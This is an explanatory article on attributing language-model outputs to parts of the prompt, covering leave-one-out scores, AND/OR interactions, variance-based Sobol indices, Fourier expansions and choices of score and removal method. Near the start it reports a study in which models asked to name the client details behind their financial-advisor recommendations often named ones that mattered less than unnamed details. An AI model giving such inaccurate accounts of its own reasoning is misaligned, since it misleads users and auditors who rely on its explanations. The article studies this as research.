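# When can a language model's behaviour be attributed to a small part of its input?

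## What does it mean to attribute an output to part of an input?

Input attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by identifying the parts of the input that led to it. A language model's input is a text called the prompt, which may contain a question, instructions and several documents. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picks a token, and repeats until the response is complete. People who ask where a response came from usually want a short answer, such as a sentence, a document or a few words, and many methods produce one. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods across machine learning that remove part of the input and observe how the output changes. The paper traces this approach to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds a cause by comparing two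 cases that differ in a single circumstance.

Attribution has practical uses. A developer debugging a wrong response wants to find the passage that the model misread, and a reader checking sources wants to know whether a statement came from the supplied documents. An auditor wants to know which facts about a person drove a decision. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, found that asking the model is an unreliable way to learn this. They had eight models and settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families match clients with financial advisors and name the three client details that mattered most. In 57.6% of responses, changing some unnamed detail altered the recommendation more often than changing one of the three named ones.

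Consider a prompt of four sentences and a question:

> The March invoice came to 170 euros. The April invoice came to 260 euros. The customer paid both by bank transfer. The office opens at nine. How much was the April invoice?

The model responds "260 euros". Nearly everyone would say that the second sentence caused this response. To check that judgement, we have to say what would count against it.

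### Input parts, masks and the value function

The first step is to divide the prompt into input parts, the units that can receive credit. Here the parts are the four sentences, and the question stays fixed, but parts can also be tokens, paragraphs or whole documents. A mask is a list with one entry for each part, which is 1 if the part stays and 0 if the experimenter removes it (some papers use the opposite convention). The mask (1,1,1,1) represents the full prompt, and (1,0,1,1) represents the prompt without the April sentence. The number of possible masks doubles with each added part, from 2⁴ = 16 for four parts to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits, for a thousand.

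The value function v assigns each mask a number that describes the model's output on the masked input. A common choice is the log-probability of the original response. To compute it, the experimenter gives the model the masked prompt and sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in "260 euros", without having the model generate a new response. Suppose, with invented figures, that the response has probability 0.90 under the full prompt, 0.09 without the April sentence and 0.88 without the bank transfer. In natural logarithms, removing the April sentence lowers v by 2.30 and removing the bank transfer lowers it by 0.02.

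Another possible score is the model's raw score for one class, which *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses for a model that sorts texts into classes. *ProxySPEX* also replaces each removed word with a placeholder, while other researchers delete the word. Every attribution of this kind therefore depends on which score is used and how parts of the input are removed.

Attribution also concerns what caused an output, which can differ from what supports it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls a source contributive if it caused the model to make a statement and corroborative if it supports the statement. If the model had misread the April sentence and answered "620 euros", nothing in the prompt would support that answer. Removing the April sentence would still change the answer, which would help someone trace the error.

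### Necessity, sufficiency and leave-one-out

"The April sentence caused the response" can mean that the sentence was necessary, so the output changes if it is removed. It can also mean that the sentence was sufficient, so the output stays the same if everything else is removed. Both are plausibly true of the invoice prompt, which is why the question seemed easy. The definitions also apply to groups of parts. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a sufficient set as one that preserves the output, and a necessary set as one whose removal leaves the output uninformative, which is a stronger requirement than the output changing.

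In real models, necessity and sufficiency often belong to different parts of the input. Pawar and colleagues wrote 100 synthetic client profiles with 18 details each. To measure necessity, they swapped one detail for a very different value and counted how often the recommended advisor changed. To measure sufficiency, they blanked out the other 17 details and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same. They then ranked the three details each model had named, once by each measure. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.18 and 0.35, depending on the model. Rankings of three items are coarse, but correlations this low suggest that neither measure is a good substitute for the other.

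The simplest scoring rule built on necessity is leave-one-out. The score of a part is the value of the full prompt minus the value of the prompt without that part:

score of part i = v(everything) − v(everything except i)

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses this definition with log-probability as the value function, and the 2.30 and 0.02 above are leave-one-out scores. The method takes one run of the model for each part and one for the full prompt, so five runs for the invoices and 1,001 for a thousand sentences. However, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta et al., 2026) proves that the number of evaluations need not grow with the length of the prompt. If v varies smoothly enough as parts fade out, on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε evaluations suffice with high probability for a tolerated error ε.

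The reverse of leave-one-out, which Covert and colleagues list as "include individual", starts with every part removed, adds one part, and records the change in the output. It tests whether each part is sufficient for the output, while leave-one-out tests whether it is necessary.

### The AND prompt and the OR prompt

Two-sentence prompts are enough to show where these scores go wrong. Let v be 1 if the model still gives its original response and 0 otherwise.

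The AND prompt reads: "The March invoice came to 170 euros. The April invoice came to 260 euros. How much were the two together?" The model responds "430 euros", and it needs both of the first two sentences to reach that answer. The OR prompt reads: "The April invoice came to 260 euros. For April the customer owed 260 euros. How much was the April invoice?" Either of the first two sentences is enough to answer this question.

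| Sentences kept | Mask | v, AND prompt | v, OR prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| first only | (1,0) | 0 | 1 |
| second only | (0,1) | 0 | 1 |
| neither | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |

In the AND prompt, removing either sentence lowers v from 1 to 0, so each sentence gets a leave-one-out score of 1. In the OR prompt, removing either sentence leaves v unchanged, so each scores 0. Those zeros correctly show that neither sentence is necessary on its own, but they don't show that neither matters, because removing both loses the answer. Adding each sentence alone to an empty prompt gives the opposite pattern, with scores of 0 and 0 for AND and 1 and 1 for OR. The leave-one-out scores also don't sum to the effect of removing both sentences. Removing both lowers v by 1 in each prompt, while the scores sum to 2 for AND and 0 for OR.

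AND is the more familiar pattern in language. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" mean "beginner" only when they appear together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although each word is negative by itself and the praise comes from the pair. As Qin and colleagues note, OR has the same structure with "kept" and "removed" exchanged, so the answer disappears exactly when both sentences are removed.

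OR prompts occur in practice because reports restate their charts in prose and repeat their main figures in summaries. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) counted such copies in a benchmark of questions about long PDF documents, where annotators had marked the location of the evidence for each answer. For 19.5% of the test questions, a fact that the answer required also appeared elsewhere in the document. In one case, a chart on page 7 gave a share of voters as 92%, and the text on that page, a chart on page 34 and a sentence on page 34 all repeated the figure. Two human reviewers found more copies in a subsample, which would put the rate nearer a third, though that correction rests on few questions.

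Yuan and colleagues then took inputs that also held a copy, covered the marked region with a gray box and asked again. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol kept 93.8% of its correct answers. When they covered every annotated copy, it kept 53.1%. Across the four models, between 41% and 56% of correct answers stayed correct when the marked region was covered but not when all copies were. Each model's percentages come from only 25 to 32 items, chosen because they had a copy, so they measure how badly a one-region test does when a copy is present, not how often it fails in general. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that leave-one-out also breaks down in teams of AI agents when every agent has a clone, because the clone makes up for the agent that the experimenter removes.

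Masking all the copies together fixes the test for dependence on the fact, but it doesn't show which copy the model used. Suppose one model always uses the first sentence of the OR prompt and uses the second only when the first is missing, while another model does the reverse. Both models have exactly the values in the table. Removal can therefore establish what an output depends on, but the value function doesn't include how the model produced that output.

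### Three meanings of "short"

A complete account of how v depends on the input would list the value of v for every mask. For two sentences, that is the four-row table above. For a thousand sentences, the table would have 2^1000 rows, so any explanation a person can read has to summarize it, and the different ways of summarizing it are easy to confuse.

A few-input explanation is a claim that the output depends almost entirely on a small set of input parts, where the dependence can take any form. The exact version is a k-junta, which O'Donnell (2021) defines in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* as a function that depends on at most k of its inputs. An additive explanation gives each input part a score, and the effect of a set of parts is the sum of their scores. An input with a thousand parts therefore needs only a thousand scores to cover its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. A few-interaction explanation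 is a short list of effects, each belonging to one part or to several together. An interaction here is an effect of several parts together that is not the sum of effects of smaller sets of them.

Suppose a prompt contains a log of 1,000 entries, five of which record someone pressing a lamp's switch. The lamp is off at first, and the prompt asks whether it is on at the end. Let v be 1 if the model answers "on" and 0 if it answers "off", and suppose the model reasons correctly from whatever entries it receives. Then v is 1 when the number of presses among those entries is odd and 0 when it is even. Mathematicians call this function the parity of the five entries.

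A few-input explanation exists: the answer depends on those five entries and on none of the other 995. So does a few-interaction explanation. If m₁ to m₅ are the mask values of the five presses, then

v = ½ − ½ (1 − 2m₁)(1 − 2m₂)(1 − 2m₃)(1 − 2m₄)(1 − 2m₅)

which is a constant and one effect belonging to all five entries together.

No additive explanation works. For any one press, there are 16 ways to keep or remove the other four. Keeping that press turns the lamp on in the eight cases where an even number of the others remains and off in the eight where an odd number remains, so its average effect is zero. More generally, O'Donnell proves that when all masks are equally likely, the parities of two different sets of inputs are uncorrelated. A single entry is a set of one, so the parity of five entries is uncorrelated with each entry, and hence with any weighted sum of entries. The best additive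 prediction is therefore ½ for every mask, which accounts for none of the variation in v.

Leave-one-out identifies the right five entries here but fails to predict the effect of removing two of them. With all five presses in place, removing any one turns the lamp off, so each press scores 1 and the other 995 entries score 0. Adding the scores of two presses predicts that removing both will lower v by 2, but three presses remain, so the lamp stays on and v does not change.

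Two variations on the example distinguish the remaining cases. If all 1,000 entries are presses, a single effect still describes v, but that effect involves every entry, so no small set of entries is enough. If the prompt instead contains 1,000 letters of complaint and v is the number of complaints the model counts, each letter adds exactly 1 to v. An additive explanation is then perfect, but the output depends on every letter and the explanation lists 1,000 effects.

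| Prompt | Few inputs | One added score per input | Few interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 presses among 1,000 log entries | yes | no | yes |
| 1,000 presses | no | no | yes |
| 1,000 complaints to count | no | yes | no |

The last column depends on what counts as a single effect. The table uses products of factors of the form (1 − 2m), as in the formula above. Multiplying that formula out gives AND effects instead, which switch on only when all their members are present. The five presses then take a manageable 31 effects, but the 1,000 presses take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1.

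An explanation that uses only k parts of the input needs at most 2ᵏ terms to describe their effects, counting the constant, whichever form one uses. That is 32 terms for five parts and 1,048,576 for twenty. So even if a response does depend on only twenty sentences of a long prompt, knowing this may not let a reader say what would happen if one of them changed.

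## How does variance-based analysis separate single inputs from interactions?

The lamp and the letters of complaint are extreme cases, where each kind of short explanation either works perfectly or fails completely. Most outputs lie in between, so it helps to measure how much of an output's behaviour comes from single input parts and how much from combinations of them. Variance-based sensitivity analysis does this by varying all of a function's inputs at random and dividing the variance of the output among the inputs and their combinations. Scientists mostly use it on simulations. Mazo and Tournier (2024), in *An inference method for global sensitivity analysis*, apply it to models of how a cell chooses its fate and of microbial populations, and in both models interactions account for a significant share of the variance.

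For a prompt, variance-based analysis varies the entries of the mask. The experimenter keeps or removes each input part with probability one half, independently of the others, and computes the value function v. Over many such masks, v has a mean and a variance, which is its average squared distance from the mean. All the figures below assume this sampling, and other removal rates would change them.

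Analysts call variance-based analysis global because it covers the whole range of a function's inputs, while local methods measure rates of change around one point. When the inputs are mask entries, that whole range consists of partial copies of one prompt, so the analysis explains a single response. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) used it this way on image classifiers in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. They faded random regions of one picture toward a plain baseline and analysed how the classifier's score varied.

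### Splitting the output into effects

The Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition expresses v as a sum of effects f_u, one for each set u of input parts. The effect f_u depends only on which parts in u remain. With two parts,

v = f_∅ + f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂

where f_∅ is a constant, f₁ and f₂ are main effects and f₁₂ is an interaction. The construction starts from the smallest sets. The constant f_∅ is the mean of v over all masks. To find f₁, fix the state of the first part, average v over the states of all the others, and subtract f_∅. To find f₁₂, fix the first two parts, average over the rest, and subtract f_∅, f₁ and f₂. In general,

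f_u = (average of v with the parts in u fixed) − (sum of f_w over all smaller sets w inside u)

In the AND prompt, the model is asked for the total of two invoices and needs both sentences to answer. It gives its answer for one mask in four, so f_∅ = ¼. The average of v is ½ when the first sentence is kept and 0 when it is removed. Subtracting f_∅ from these averages gives the first sentence a main effect of +¼ when kept and −¼ when removed, and the second sentence has the same main effect. The interaction is what remains of v after subtracting f_∅ and both main effects.

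| Sentences kept | v | f_∅ | f₁ | f₂ | f₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| first only | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| second only | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | ¼ | −¼ |
| neither | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | ¼ |

The main effects are not zero, even though neither sentence can produce the answer alone, because a main effect is an average over the states of the other parts. Keeping the first sentence raises v by 1 when the second is present and by 0 when it is absent, so it raises v by ½ on average, which is the distance from −¼ to +¼. If we measure from an empty prompt instead, the same function has a single AND effect and no main effects. The division between single parts and interactions therefore depends on the starting point, which in variance-based analysis is the average masked prompt.

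### Why the variances add up

In the table, each effect averages to zero when one of its own parts varies and the other stays fixed. This holds for every effect in the decomposition because the construction subtracts all the lower-order averages. Mazo and Tournier note that the decomposition is unique because no other set of effects that sums to v has this property.

The same property makes the effects uncorrelated. Take two different sets of parts, u and w. At least one part, say i, belongs to one set and not the other. Suppose it belongs to u. Now hold every other part fixed and toss the coin for i. The effect f_w doesn't change, since it does not depend on i, while f_u averages to zero. The product f_u f_w therefore averages to zero as well. That is true however the other parts are fixed, so it is true over all masks. Statisticians call such effects orthogonal, and the variance of a sum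 of orthogonal effects is the sum of their variances:

Var(v) = sum of Var(f_u) over all non-empty sets u

Each part's coin toss must be independent of the others. If removing one sentence made another more likely to be removed, holding the other parts fixed would change the odds of removing i, and f_u might no longer average to zero. The variances would then no longer add up to the total variance, as *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) explains for dependent inputs in general.

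In the AND prompt, each of the three effects is always +¼ or −¼, so each has variance 1/16, and the three variances add up to 3/16. This equals the variance of v calculated directly, which is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16 because v is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise.

### The indices

Dividing the variance of an effect by the variance of v gives that effect's share:

share(u) = Var(f_u) / Var(v)

The shares of all non-empty sets sum to 1. In the AND prompt, the two main effects and the interaction each have a share of 1/3. The standard indices are sums of shares.

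| Quantity | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index of part i | share({i}) | the fraction of the variance that disappears, on average, once the state of part i is known |
| Closed index of a set u | sum of share(w) over all sets w inside u, including u | the fraction that disappears, on average, once the states of all parts in u are known |
| Total index of part i | sum of share(u) over all sets u that contain i | the fraction that remains, on average, when the state of every part except i is known |
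| Mean dimension | sum of (number of parts in u) × share(u) | the average number of parts per effect, weighted by share |

For the AND prompt, the first-order indices are 1/3 each, the closed index of the two sentences together is 1, and each total index is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The mean dimension is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3.

The readings in the table come from two equivalent formulas. The closed index of u is Var(E[v | u]) / Var(v), where E[v | u] is the average of v given the states of the parts in u. This average is the best prediction of v from those parts alone, so the closed index is the highest faithfulness, or R², that a few-input explanation using only u can reach. R² is the fraction of v's variance over masks that an explanation predicts. The total index of part i is E[Var(v | all parts except i)] / Var(v), the share of variance that part i still causes, on average, when the other parts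 are fixed. It is zero exactly when v does not depend on part i, whereas a part with a first-order index of zero may still affect v through interactions.

Total indices usually sum to more than 1 because an interaction counts toward the total index of every part it involves. An interaction of three parts, for example, is counted three times. The sum of the total indices is called the mean dimension, and for the AND prompt it is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) describes the shares as a probability distribution over sets of inputs. The mean dimension is the expected size of a set drawn from that distribution. Shapley effects, a related measure, divide each interaction equally among its parts, so they sum to 1.

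These indices are closely related to leave-one-out. Let Δ be the value of v with part i minus its value without it, when coin tosses decide the state of the other parts. Ordinary leave-one-out measures Δ once, with everything else present. The indices use its average and its average square over all masks:

first-order index = (mean of Δ)² / (4 Var(v))

total index = (mean of Δ²) / (4 Var(v))

In the AND prompt, Δ is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so its mean and its mean square are both ½, and the formulas give 1/3 and 2/3. The gap between the two indices is the variance of Δ divided by 4 Var(v), so it measures how much the effect of removing a part depends on what else is in the prompt. Fel and colleagues read this gap as a sign of interaction in images. In a picture of a lynx, the tips of the ears mattered to the classifier only when an eye was also visible.

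Replacing v with an approximation changes the indices little if the error is small compared with how much v varies. *Sensitivity-Aware Surrogate Modeling with Random Feature Expansions* (2026) proves that if the approximation has a root-mean-square error below ε, no index changes by more than 4ε divided by the standard deviation of v. An error of 1% of the standard deviation can therefore change an index by at most 0.04. When v hardly varies, even a small ε can change the indices completely.

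### What the shares leave out

In the OR prompt, either sentence is enough for the model to answer correctly. It does so for three of the four masks, so f_∅ = ¾. The average of v is 1 when the first sentence is kept and ½ when it is removed, so the main effect is again +¼ or −¼. The interaction is −¼ when both sentences are present or both are absent, and +¼ when exactly one is present. These interaction values have the opposite sign to those in the AND prompt.

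Every variance is therefore the same as before. The first-order indices are 1/3, the total indices are 2/3 and the mean dimension is 4/3, both for a prompt that works only with both sentences and for one that works with either sentence alone. The two prompts can't be told apart from the indices. Main effects have the same problem, since a sentence that makes the response less likely can have the same index as one that makes it more likely. Variance shares measure the size of an effect but not its direction, which can be recovered only from the effects themselves. A positive value of f₁₂ when both sentences are present means that together they raise v by more than their main effects predict, and a negative value means that they overlap.

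### Masks, parities and Fourier coefficients

For on/off inputs, the decomposition takes a simple form that computer scientists know under another name. Let sᵢ be +1 if part i stays and −1 if it goes. An effect f_u averages to zero over the two states of any part in u, so its values in those two states must be equal and opposite. Changing the state of any one part in u therefore reverses the sign of f_u. Only one kind of function does this, a constant c_u times the product of the sᵢ for the parts in u. That product is the parity of the set, up to sign the same product that described the lamp. The two invoice prompts become

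AND: v = ¼ + ¼s₁ + ¼s₂ + ¼s₁s₂

OR: v = ¾ + ¼s₁ + ¼s₂ − ¼s₁s₂

This is the Fourier expansion of v, and the constants c_u are its Fourier coefficients. Each one is the average over all masks of v times the parity of u. A parity is always +1 or −1, so the variance of f_u is c_u², and

share(u) = c_u² / Var(v)

O'Donnell calls c_u² the weight of the function on u and notes that squaring the coefficients loses some information. Here, the lost information is the coefficient's sign, which distinguishes AND from OR.

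The two fields separately developed much of the same vocabulary. For a function whose output is always +1 or −1, O'Donnell (2012), in the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, defines the influence of an input as the probability that flipping that input changes the output. He extends the definition to functions with other values and proves that the influence equals the sum of c_u² over all sets that contain the input. Dividing that sum by the variance gives the total index. O'Donnell describes the sum of all influences as a measure of the "average degree" of the expansion, and dividing it by the variance gives the mean dimension. Theorems about Boolean functions therefore apply directly to masked prompts. Kang and colleagues use this in SPEX, which estimates the Fourier coefficients of a language model's output over masks and converts them into other measures of interaction, including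 Shapley values.

In the same notation, the lamp prompt is

v = ½ + ½s₁s₂s₃s₄s₅

and the variance is ¼, all of which belongs to the five presses together. Each press has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. The other 995 entries have total indices of 0, and the mean dimension is 5. The closed index of any four presses is 0, so knowing the state of four of them does nothing to predict whether the lamp is on. The closed index of all five is 1.

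### The ceiling on additive explanations

The Fourier expansion shows how well the best additive explanation can do. Any additive prediction has the form a₀ + a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, because a score of b for keeping a part is the same as b/2 for keeping it and −b/2 for removing it, with the constant adjusted to match. Subtracting the prediction from v leaves three groups of terms:

- a constant, c_∅ − a₀
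- a term (cᵢ − aᵢ)sᵢ for each part
- every interaction, c_u times the parity of u, for sets of two or more parts

These terms are orthogonal, so the mean squared error is the sum of their squares:

error = (c_∅ − a₀)² + sum of (cᵢ − aᵢ)² + sum of c_u² over all sets of two or more parts

The scores appear only in the first two terms. Setting a₀ = c_∅ and aᵢ = cᵢ makes both of them zero, and no choice of scores can reduce the third. The error of the best additive explanation is therefore the whole variance of the interactions. Since R² equals 1 − error/Var(v), what remains is the share of the main effects:

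best additive R² = sum of the first-order indices

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any rate of keeping parts. In that paper, the parts are training examples and v describes the trained model's prediction on a test example, but the algebra is the same. The theorem also shows that the best score for a part is its leave-one-out effect averaged over random subsets of the other parts.

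For the AND prompt, the best score is ½ for each sentence, with a constant of −¼. The predictions are ¾ with both sentences, ¼ with one and −¼ with neither. Each is off by ¼, so the mean squared error is 1/16 and R² is 1 − (1/16)/(3/16) = 2/3. The same scores with a constant of +¼ also give an R² of 2/3 for the OR prompt. Ordinary leave-one-out scores are 1 and 1 for AND and 0 and 0 for OR. Even with the best constant, both pairs have an R² of 0, which is no better than predicting the mean every time.

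| Prompt | First-order index of each relevant part | Total index of each relevant part | Mean dimension | Best additive R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, 2 sentences | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| OR, 2 sentences | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 5 presses among 1,000 entries | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1,000 presses | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 complaints to count | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling applies to any list of per-part scores, whatever method produced it, but only when someone adds the scores to make a prediction. Total indices also give one number per part, and in the lamp prompt they identify the five presses exactly, though a reader can't tell from them whether the lamp will be on. A low mean dimension does not imply a small number of relevant inputs. Counting complaints, in the last row of the table, has the lowest possible mean dimension but depends on all 1,000 letters.

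Saunshi and colleagues also explain why addition might work well for some complicated models. An interaction's sign reverses when any one of its members is added or removed, so the more members it has, the less likely its sign is to stay the same from one random subset of the parts to another that partly overlaps it. If the two subsets give similar outputs, interactions with many members can't contribute much to the output. A high similarity score therefore limits the error of the best additive prediction. In their experiment, about 44% of 1,000 test examples scored above 0.9, where 1 means perfect similarity, and examples near the model's decision boundary scored low. However, the score includes the constant c_∅, which weakens this evidence. An output with a large mean can score close to 1 even if all its variation comes from interactions, and a model that is confident about an example has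 a large mean output on the scale they used.

### From numerical integration to neural networks

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 to study U-statistics, which are averages of a function over all small groups drawn from a sample. Ilya Sobol' proposed it again in 1969 for numerical integration and published the closed index in the early 1990s, and Homma and Saltelli added the total index in 1996. Researchers began to study the size of interactions because some integration methods worked surprisingly well on functions with very many inputs. Art Owen, the statistician who introduced the mean dimension, addresses this puzzle in *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017). A function has a low effective dimension, however many inputs it has, if high-dimensional effects hold less than 1% of its variance. Those effects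 then cause at most 1% of the squared error of plain random sampling, so the advantage of a far more accurate method must come from the low-dimensional effects.

Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, applied the idea to a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network took 784 pixels as input and classified 98.5% of unseen images correctly. For each of the ten digits, they computed the mean dimension of the network's raw score under 13 ways of drawing random pixel values. The results lay between 1.35 and about 2.0.

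A mean dimension this low means that very large interactions can account for little of the variance. If a fraction q of the variance came from interactions among 100 or more pixels, the mean dimension would be at least 1 + 99q, so a value of 2.0 limits q to about 1% or less. A low mean dimension is weaker evidence for additive explanations, which leave out interactions. Every interaction involves at least two inputs, so the first-order indices must sum to at least 2 minus the mean dimension. At 1.35, this guarantees that main effects hold at least 65% of the variance, but at 1.92, the paper's highest value for raw scores, it guarantees only 8%.

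Hoyt and Owen drew each pixel independently, as the decomposition requires. The resulting images do not look like real digits, which is a weakness of the experiment. Hahn and colleagues later analysed image networks using uncorrelated combinations of pixels, which reduces this problem but does not make the inputs fully independent.

The results also changed greatly depending on whether Hoyt and Owen analysed the network's raw scores or its probabilities. The network's last step, softmax, turns the ten raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentiating turns sums into products, and products can contain large interactions. When pixel values were drawn from images of a single digit, the mean dimension of the probabilities ranged from 2.83 to 36.12. In one case with purely random pixels, the probability of the digit 1 varied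 so little that its estimated mean dimension was 4,109, although no function of 784 pixels can have a mean dimension above 784.

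## How far does the answer depend on what is scored and how inputs are removed?

The mean dimension of Hoyt and Owen's digit network depended heavily on which score they analysed, and other choices can matter as much. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the main families of attribution methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, so a list of scores means little without an explanation of how they were computed. Language models involve choices that classifiers don't, because each token they generate becomes part of the input for the next.

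### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that anyone who reports attribution scores should specify five things. For the invoice prompt, they could be:

| Element | What it settles | Invoice prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Score | which number describes the output | log-probability |
| What is held fixed | which text stays in place and can't receive credit | the question and the response |
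| Target output | which piece of the response to explain | "260 euros" |
| Generation process | how the model produces the response | one token at a time |
| Eligible inputs | which parts can receive credit | the four sentences |

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and someone asks which words explain "noir". If the earlier French words can receive credit, they get most of it, because they help to predict what comes next. If the analyst holds them fixed and gives credit only to the prompt, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct, but the first measures the influence of all the preceding words, while the second measures the influence of the prompt given the French already written.

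Nguyen measured this effect on 120 questions from a public dataset, which a small open model answered in at most 16 tokens. The attribution method was Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. When every token was eligible for attribution, 29% went to the model's own earlier tokens, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt (which holds general instructions), and 36% to tokens that only mark the format of the chat.

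The prompt matters more than these figures show, because the model's earlier tokens are themselves a result of the prompt. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude from such figures that the prompt mattered little. In the invoice example, the model can predict "euros" from the "260" it has just written, but it wrote "260" because of the April sentence. Crediting "260" is correct for that step but leaves out where the figure came from. A developer who made this mistake with a false statement in a summary might adjust how the model picks tokens and never look for the passage it misread.

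When Nguyen held the earlier tokens fixed, the ranking of the prompt's tokens changed too. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the original, and the two rankings shared on average 56% of their top five tokens. These numbers come from one attribution method and short answers, and the 29% would probably be different for long responses.

Holding generated text fixed can also hide the effect of removing an input. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, holds all generated tokens fixed because they form the reasoning under study. This would work badly for explaining only the final answer. If the model's reasoning already contains "the April invoice was 260 euros", removing the April sentence from the prompt may hardly change the answer's probability, because the figure is still in the reasoning.

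One alternative is to let the model respond again to each masked prompt and score how similar the new response is to the original, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) do in *llmSHAP*. Removing an input can then change the model's reasoning and, through it, the answer, but the score measures similarity rather than probability. "The invoice was 170 euros" is close in wording to "The invoice was 260 euros", so the score may fall only slightly even though the answer is now wrong.

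### The same evidence on two scales

The choice of score affects how prompt tokens are ranked, even with everything else fixed. Nguyen attributed the same token using its raw score, its log-probability and its probability. The correlations between the three rankings of prompt tokens ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. The lowest was between probability and log-probability, although these two always rise and fall together.

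The score can also decide whether there is an interaction at all. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability. Suppose each of two sentences adds 4 to the log-odds of an answer, starting from −2:

| Sentences kept | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | 0.12 |
| either one | 2 | 0.88 |
| both | 6 | 0.998 |

On the log-odds scale, the effects of the two sentences add, with no interaction. On the probability scale, a sentence adds 0.76 by itself but only 0.12 when the other is present, because probabilities can't exceed 1. If each sentence is independently kept or removed with equal probability, the interaction accounts for 21% of the variance in the probability. Log-odds are better for measuring how much evidence each sentence supplies, and probabilities are better for measuring how often the answer would change.

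Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested both scales on models that return probabilities for a fixed set of options and generate no text. The test prompts contained planted rules, so Delaunay knew which words should interact. One OR rule, for example, was to classify a medical note as needing immediate care if either of two code words appeared. With log-odds, the method recovered 89% to 100% of the planted OR interactions, compared with 57% to 82% with probabilities. Only 28 prompts had OR rules, so a few cases can shift these percentages noticeably. The two scales did about equally well on AND rules.

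### What stands in for a removed part

Researchers disagree about whether to delete part of the input or replace it with a placeholder. Qin and colleagues replace each word with a special mask token and argue that this avoids unnatural inputs. Delaunay argues that the mask token itself makes the input unnatural for models that generate text from left to right, because they never saw such a token in their main training. Delaunay's objection seems stronger for those models, but deletion moves all later tokens to new positions and requires splitting the text into tokens again. To avoid this, *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text in place and prevents the rest of the input from drawing on the hidden token.

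Fumagalli and colleagues sort removal methods by how much they use the distribution of real inputs:

- Baseline removal replaces the missing part with one fixed value. Deletion and placeholders both belong here.
- Marginal removal averages the output over values drawn from the whole population of inputs, whatever the remaining parts are.
- Conditional removal averages only over values that occur together with the remaining parts.

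Suppose a model gives a support ticket priority (v = 1) whenever the customer has a business plan. The ticket also states the company's size, which the model ignores. Half of all customers are large companies. Of these, 90% have a business plan, compared with 10% of small companies, so half of all customers have one. The ticket to be explained comes from a large company with a business plan, and the fixed baseline is a small company with a free plan. Each main effect is the change in v when one detail is kept rather than neither, and the interaction is the rest of the change when both are kept.

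| | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v with neither detail | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v with the plan only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v with the size only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Main effect of the plan | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Main effect of the size | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Conditional removal gives credit to a detail that the model never uses, because that detail is correlated with one it does use (a large company probably has a business plan). It also produces an interaction in a model that depends on a single input. Fumagalli and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with four correlated inputs, only three of which affected the target. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional removal gave the irrelevant input as large an individual effect as the other three. Correlation did not affect the results of baseline removal.

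Conditional removal therefore does not reliably show which inputs a model uses, but it measures what each input reveals about the output. An auditor might want to know this, for example to find out whether company size predicts who gets priority. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to prompts. It removes one token's information from the model's own probabilities, which amounts to averaging over the tokens that could have appeared in its place.

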